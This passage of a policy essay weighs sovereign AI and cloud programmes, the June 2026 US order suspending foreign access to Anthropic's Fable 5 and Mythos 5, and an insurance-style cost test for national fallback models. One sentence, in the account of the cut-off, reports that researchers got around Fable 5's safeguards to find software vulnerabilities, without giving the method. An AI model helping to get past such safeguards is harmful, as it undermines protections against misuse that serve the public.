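Sukumar considers the American companies' offers to Europe largely cosmetic, because a promise to keep data in Europe can't override their duties under American law. But he worries most about the Global South. Amazon plans a European version of its domain name service, which looks up the numerical addresses of websites, and a European authority to issue the certificates that prove a website is genuine. The management team of this business's parent company would include "a government security and privacy official". Sukumar fears that governments elsewhere will demand similar arrangements and use them to censor or spy. He says India and Brazil had been moving towards supporting an open internet, and will now see that pressuring companies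 to separate national infrastructure works.

Sukumar argues that sovereign clouds are a cosmetic change and that they could break up the internet. Both can be true if the technical changes are real but protect Europeans from the wrong thing. The prediction about the Global South is still only a prediction, and Sukumar concedes that, for now, sovereign clouds will probably run on the same technical standards as ordinary ones.

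### Control at the top of the stack

Chavez makes a related criticism of the American government's own offer. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, promised foreign governments sovereign AI "within your borders, under your control", according to consensusdrift's *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*. Chavez argues that this means control over deployment. A partner country decides how to configure a system and what rules govern its use, but the chips, the frontier models and much of the cloud beneath it remain American or under American control. Washington has not guaranteed uninterrupted access or the right to keep using the technology if the relationship breaks down.

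Control over deployment may be all a health ministry needs if it wants a chatbot to follow national privacy law, but it does not help a government that mainly fears what the US government might do.

Yew and colleagues compare this arrangement with the twentieth-century oil industry. The American company that became Aramco called its business in Saudi Arabia a partnership and presented itself as helping to build the nation, much as Nvidia does now. In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company used complicated royalty formulas to keep disputes about money from becoming disputes about control. Producing countries still depended on foreign expertise after they nationalised their oil, because the companies had mostly taught local workers to operate particular machines and had done the engineering and research elsewhere. Yew and colleagues recommend that governments measure how much skill a supplier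 transfers, and count training in one vendor's tools separately from training that engineers could use anywhere.

They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect. Oil companies came to extract something the country already had, whereas Nvidia comes to sell something. A government that seizes a data centre gets chips that will be outdated in a few years, while an oilfield would keep producing for decades. But Saudi Arabia did eventually take over Aramco, which is evidence that a country can start with a foreign operator and end up in charge, given a long time and many trained people.

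### An Emirati supercomputer in India

In February 2026 G42, a technology group chaired by the Emirati national security adviser, agreed to set up a supercomputer in India with an Abu Dhabi university and the American chip company Cerebras. The machine will perform eight billion billion calculations a second. Joshi regards the deal as a promising example of managed interdependence. The money is Emirati, the hardware is American, and the project must follow Indian rules, including a requirement to keep the data in India.

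Joshi also cites reports that G42 is creating a network of sites that it builds, owns and operates for governments, and that India was the first to sign on. If the supercomputer works this way, an Emirati company will be able to switch it off. Indian authorities could take over the building, but would then need people who know how to run Cerebras machines.

The data is better protected. It stays under Indian law, and the CLOUD Act matters only if a company under American jurisdiction possesses or controls it. Cerebras has no data to hand over if it just sells the hardware, but it might if its engineers help run the machine. The terms of the maintenance contract therefore matter a great deal to India.

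Upgrades depend on Cerebras and the American government. Cerebras and Nvidia are both American, so choosing Cerebras gives India a second supplier but leaves it dependent on the same country. The American government restricted exports to the Emirates in 2023 because of their ties to Chinese technology firms, then treated them more favourably in a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) published in July. It could change course again. Assuming that the November rule covers Cerebras's chips, it also affects who may use the machine, because the exporter would need a licence if it knew that the site would provide a lot of computing to Chinese companies.

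India gets a powerful machine that somebody else paid for and keeps its own rules on data. In return, Abu Dhabi gains the ability to interrupt India's computing, which Washington already has. That may be a good bargain for a country that already buys all its GPUs from American firms, but it would be odd to call it independence.

### What suppliers cannot take back

The critics' argument is weakest where the customer already has the chips and model weights. A government that rents a foreign model can lose access overnight, but one that holds the chips and weights itself can keep running the model. The November rule, for example, gives data centres that already provide a lot of computing to companies from embargoed countries 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat applies to chips they have yet to buy, and Morrison Foerster calls some of the US government's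 claims about existing deployments contestable.

That threat grows with time. If computing performance per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years, as Epoch AI estimates, a country cut off from new chips would after five years be competing with buyers who get nearly eight times as much for their money. But it would have had several years to find another supplier or settle the dispute, while a ministry that loses its only cloud service has to find a replacement the same day.

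The label "sovereignty washing" is fair when a company calls a cloud sovereign merely because the servers are nearby, but it is unfair to a service such as S3NS. The software still comes from Google, but a French company has replaced the American owner and operator, so a buyer who wants protection from American court orders gets real protection for the extra money.

Defenders also point out that the United States and China depend on other countries. According to Just Security, China has about 90 percent of the world's capacity for refining rare earths, which AI chips and data centres need, and has already restricted exports. The United States relies on Taiwan for advanced chips. If sovereignty meant total independence, almost no country would qualify, and the term would not help distinguish good programmes from bad ones.

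Critics can still object that the dependence is lopsided. China can answer an American chip ban by withholding rare earths. The Netherlands and South Korea could withhold chipmaking equipment and memory chips, respectively. Chavez argues that countries gain leverage by producing part of the supply chain, because a disruption then hurts everyone in it. Most of the 67 countries in the CNAS index have nothing comparable to withhold. They can work out how long their hospitals, tax offices and armed forces could keep working after a supplier stopped cooperating, and decide how much they want to extend that time.

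## The reply that control is worth paying for

Defenders of sovereign AI can concede that a national model is second-rate and depends on foreign chips, because their best argument is that domestic capability is insurance. A government pays for it every year so that hospitals, companies and armed forces can keep working if a foreign supplier stops serving them. Critics could once reply that Washington, though it had restricted chips, had never cut its allies off from an AI model, but that stopped being true in June 2026.

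### The cut-off of June 2026

On Tuesday 9 June, the American company Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners working on cyber defence.

At 5:21 pm Washington time that Friday, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its older models available. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order by letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos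 Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing in Lawfare, call it the first American export control on an AI model rather than on chips.

The government's reasons are still unclear because the letter is not public, as Tech Policy Press notes. Anthropic says officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. The company replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Tech Policy Press also mentions a single-source claim that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The reason probably mattered less to foreign customers than how Washington acted. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that it published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies.

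Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, responded that weekend by saying, "It is never a good idea to have one option," according to Gillies and Ma (2026) in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*. He added that nobody had done anything wrong, but it would be wrong not to diversify. Nolan (2026) collected European reactions in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it.

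At the G7 summit on 17 June, President Emmanuel Macron called the American decision "strictly nationalist", as Newsday (2026) reported. He pleaded for access and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down. He also talked with other leaders and technology executives about how to supply the most advanced models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

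On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide the next day, 19 days after withdrawing it. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed the change, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for future releases and report malicious activity, according to 9to5Mac's account of Lutnick's letter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company would give officials expanded early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless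 coding requests. Foreign customers therefore got back a slightly more restricted product, under terms their governments had no formal part in setting. Anthropic's foreign partners still had to wait for Mythos 5, and on 2 July Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was continuing to keep allies from the most powerful models.

### What a fallback is worth

A fallback is whatever a country would use if it lost its usual AI supplier. The insurance argument gives a simple test of whether to buy one. Let *p* be the chance of a cut-off in a given year, *L* the loss without the fallback, and *M* the smaller loss with it. The fallback is worth its yearly cost *C* if

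*p* × (*L* − *M*) > *C*.

Suppose the chance of a cut-off is 5 percent a year, and a cut-off would cost the country $10 billion without a fallback and $6 billion with a national model. The model would prevent $4 billion of loss, and 5 percent of that is $200 million a year. But if an open-weight model running on machines the country already has would cut the loss to $7 billion, the national model would prevent only another $1 billion, which is worth $50 million a year.

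| Yearly chance of a cut-off | Value of the open-weight fallback per year | Extra value of the national model per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $30 million | $10 million |
| 5% | $150 million | $50 million |
| 25% | $750 million | $250 million |

These figures are invented, but they show how much a model's estimated value depends on what it is compared with. A government that compares its national model with having no model will value it at four times what it adds to a free download. At 5 percent, a $50 million model that needs replacing every year just breaks even before running costs. A $5 million fine-tuned model has to prevent only another $100 million of loss to break even.

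The test is a little unfair to the defenders. People sensibly pay more for fire insurance than their average loss from fires, because a fire could ruin them, and a small state may see losing its tax system the same way. *AI and sovereignty* (Allas, 2026) adds that some domestic capability brings knowledge, skills and bargaining power even if the feared event never happens. A government should subtract the yearly value of those benefits from the cost before applying the test.

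Defenders can also misuse the test by taking the probability from one kind of event and the loss from another. In June, customers lost access to two three-day-old models for less than three weeks. A $10 billion loss would require a much longer or broader interruption, such as a year without any American model or cloud. The June event is much weaker evidence of how likely that is.

### How likely another cut-off is

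One such order in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT works out at 25 percent a year, but a single event is a very weak basis for a rate. Officials' actions since then are more informative. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Woodward and Rogoyski note that an executive order in June created a standing process for reviewing frontier models before release. They also cite reports that other leading developers have let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems. Tech Policy Press calls the result a de facto licensing regime. Officials are likely to keep improvising because, as an article from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) explains, the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so they use export controls instead.

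However, the government relented within three weeks, and American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski admit that the June episode may prove to be an exception, but they expect governments to reuse a tool that has worked.

Reviews before release may also change the form a cut-off takes. If officials catch a problem early, they have less reason to recall a model that people already use, but they may withhold it from foreigners altogether. A foreign hospital that never had the model can't depend on it, so withholding it causes no immediate disruption. The harm comes later, as foreign firms fall behind American ones. A national fallback does little to prevent that unless it is close to the frontier.

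If the US government published its criteria for restricting models, with an exemption for allies, the estimate should fall. Without such criteria, the best evidence will be how often officials restrict models over the next few years.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service afterwards. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its long alliance with Washington. Galileo is a good precedent for the defenders because allies paid billions to insure against something that might never happen. But a model can be out of date within months, while a navigation satellite does much the same job for years, so a government that wanted the same insurance in AI would have to keep paying for new models.

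### How good the fallback must be

In June, the obvious fallback for Fable 5 users was an older American model, since Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both stayed online. A national model would have helped only users for whom it was better than those two, and there can't have been many. Woodward and Rogoyski say some businesses had to stop in the middle of a task, but most of them could presumably have switched to another American model more easily than to a national one.

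A ban on all American models would set a much lower bar. Many everyday jobs in cyber defence, such as sorting logs and deciding which software to patch first, don't need a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski still call a trailing capability "a floor, not parity", because attackers may have something better. They cite a July evaluation in which the British and American governments found that the open-weight Kimi K3 remained materially behind the best closed models on cyber tasks.

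Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, doubts that the last few percentage points of capability justify the cost of a race. Nolan reports that she wants Europe to build smaller, more efficient models. She may be right about most office work, but perhaps not about cyber defence, where the side with the slightly better model may find a vulnerability first.

A ministry could test this by running a fallback on a month of its real work, alongside the model it normally uses, and counting the tasks the fallback gets wrong. The Portuguese researchers who matched the gov.pt chatbot came close to doing this for one service.

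### Whether the fallback would survive

A national model is useful as insurance against losing a foreign one only if the same event doesn't disable both. The June order applied to Anthropic, so customers who reached Fable 5 through the big cloud platforms also lost access. The order did not affect other developers' models, and a national model running on an American cloud would have kept working. If the US government restricted the cloud service instead, that model would stop working along with everything else on the service.

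The insurance test can include this risk. If there is an even chance that the cut-off also stops the national model, its extra $50 million a year falls to $25 million. A copy of the weights on the government's own machines is far safer, but the government needs the hardware to run it. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, so most users would rent it from a cloud company even though the weights are free.

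They recommend regular tests in which critical services switch from foreign models to local ones. A government could go further and disconnect a few offices from all foreign AI and cloud services for a day. It would learn which of the systems it calls sovereign still worked, and would probably find a few undocumented dependencies.

### Whether open-weight models do it more cheaply

Gordon (2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, estimated that it was three to six months behind the frontier. It charged $3.48 per million tokens (word fragments) of output from its V4 Pro model, compared with $50 for Fable 5. A ministry running the model itself would not necessarily pay that price. Even so, a national developer would struggle to beat a model this close to the frontier that someone else has already paid to train.

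CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, argues that part of the appeal of open-source AI is that no country can suddenly ban its use. The supply of new models is less secure. In July, reports that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models led Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others to publish a joint defence of open weights. Beijing could also stop Chinese companies from releasing new models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights in their own countries instead of relying on a download site or a hosted service.

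A stored copy protects against a sudden cut-off, but it doesn't help if developers everywhere stop publishing good models. That possibility is the best argument for a from-scratch programme, because a country would need more than a few weeks to assemble a team that knows how to train models. But this danger would develop slowly, and several governments could share one team to guard against it. The case for a separate national team will be weaker if the leading open-weight developers keep publishing through 2027, and much stronger if Chinese and American developers both stop.

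### Control of inference

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that most states can control inference but can't train frontier models. A state controls inference when it can run capable models, open-weight or licensed, on machines under its own authority. They estimate that this would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars for sensitive government work and critical infrastructure. If the machines cost $100 million and last four years, the cost is $25 million a year before electricity and staff, well below the $150 million that the open-weight fallback was worth in the example. The machines would also do useful work in years without a cut-off.

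Under their strategy, organisations should use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and keep an open-weight model in reserve. Where suppliers agree, contracts should require notice of a withdrawal. Governments should negotiate for continued access as they do for energy and defence supplies, asking for published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. They should also share computing with neighbours, train people who can test and run models, and keep paying for ordinary cyber security.

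Britain is already doing much of this. It has committed £2 billion to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030, and it has a public institute that tests models. Yet its largest public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Britain lost access to Fable 5 in June like everyone else, and Woodward and Rogoyski judge that its remaining exposure is mostly diplomatic.

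The advice is sensible, but its diplomatic part is the least certain. A contract clause can't override an export control, as they acknowledge by describing the withdrawal as one the provider could not fix. A promise between governments would carry more weight, but an administration that believed it faced a security emergency might break it.

### Would the critics' remedies have helped?

Tanner and colleagues, who are critical of full-stack sovereignty, recommend managed interdependence. Under this approach, a country maps and diversifies its dependence on foreign suppliers, and uses technical standards and procurement rules to ensure that customers can move their systems between them. In June, a hospital that had planned ahead in this way could have moved its work to OpenAI or an older Anthropic model that afternoon. But both companies answer to the US Commerce Department, so a map that listed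 companies without their governments would have made the hospital look safer than it was.

Joshi adds bargaining power to managed interdependence. The United Arab Emirates has hosted American supercomputers and invested in American firms, partly to secure access to frontier models. There is little sign that this would have helped during the first two weeks of the June cut-off, because the order made no exception for any country's citizens. The exemptions for Mythos on 26 June went to American organisations. Washington may treat an investor more favourably when it decides whose access to restore, but a country with little money to invest can't copy the strategy.

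Luca Belli, who directs a Brazilian research project on digital policy, bases AI sovereignty on agency, interoperability and openness. Agency is the capacity to make real choices while depending on others, such as switching providers. Interoperability makes switching easier, and openness gives people more alternatives. In *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, Belli (2026) would judge any "sovereign" project by whether it increases a country's ability to choose and reduces lock-in. Being able to switch would have helped in June, when the customers in most trouble were those who had built their work around one model. Securing that ability costs little if a government writes it into contracts from the start. But Belli concedes that interoperability is useful only if there is an alternative to connect to, so someone still has to provide a model and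 the machines to run it.

*Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) proposes that countries outside the United States and China combine their rules on AI with a modest shared pool of computing, enough to keep critical work going and negotiate a way back. It promises "reversibility, not immunity" and applies the idea to what happened in June. A pool with open-weight models already installed would have helped members whose critical work could not move to another American model. Without those models installed, the machines would have been little use for the first few days.

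García-Herrero and Dutta's argument doesn't remove one difficulty with pooling. Insurance pools work best when members suffer losses at different times. In June, every country outside the United States lost the models on the same evening, so all the members would have asked for the machines at once. They would need to agree beforehand whose hospitals and power companies came first, or build a pool large enough for everyone, which would save much less money. Pooling still spreads fixed costs such as training and testing a shared model.

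Allas asks which layers of the stack, and which uses of AI, are worth paying to control. She argues that countries usually have more alternatives than they think. They can buy something similar, make the product another way, go back to older technology or, at great expense, rebuild what they lost. The June cut-off fits her argument well, because a similar model, GPT-5.5, and an older one, Opus 4.8, were both available the same evening. Under her approach, most governments would have needed to do very little about a cut-off of this kind.

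It gives a different answer for uses where the substitutes come from the same country or take too long to arrange. Allas's example is Britain's F-35 fighters. The United States cannot simply switch them off, but it could withhold updates and spare parts. A team defending the power grid during an attack can't wait three weeks for a substitute, as an office can for a better writing assistant, so the team is a much better candidate for a local model on local machines.

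Her question also helps in judging large programmes. Nine days before the order, the European Commission announced a package that aims for €422 billion of investment over ten years, or about €42 billion a year, in chips, data centres, cloud, AI and open-source software. If the yearly chance of a cut-off is 5 percent, the package would have to prevent a loss of roughly €840 billion per cut-off to pay for itself as insurance alone. Most of the money therefore has to earn its return in years without a cut-off, and the Commission can't justify that part by citing what happened in June.
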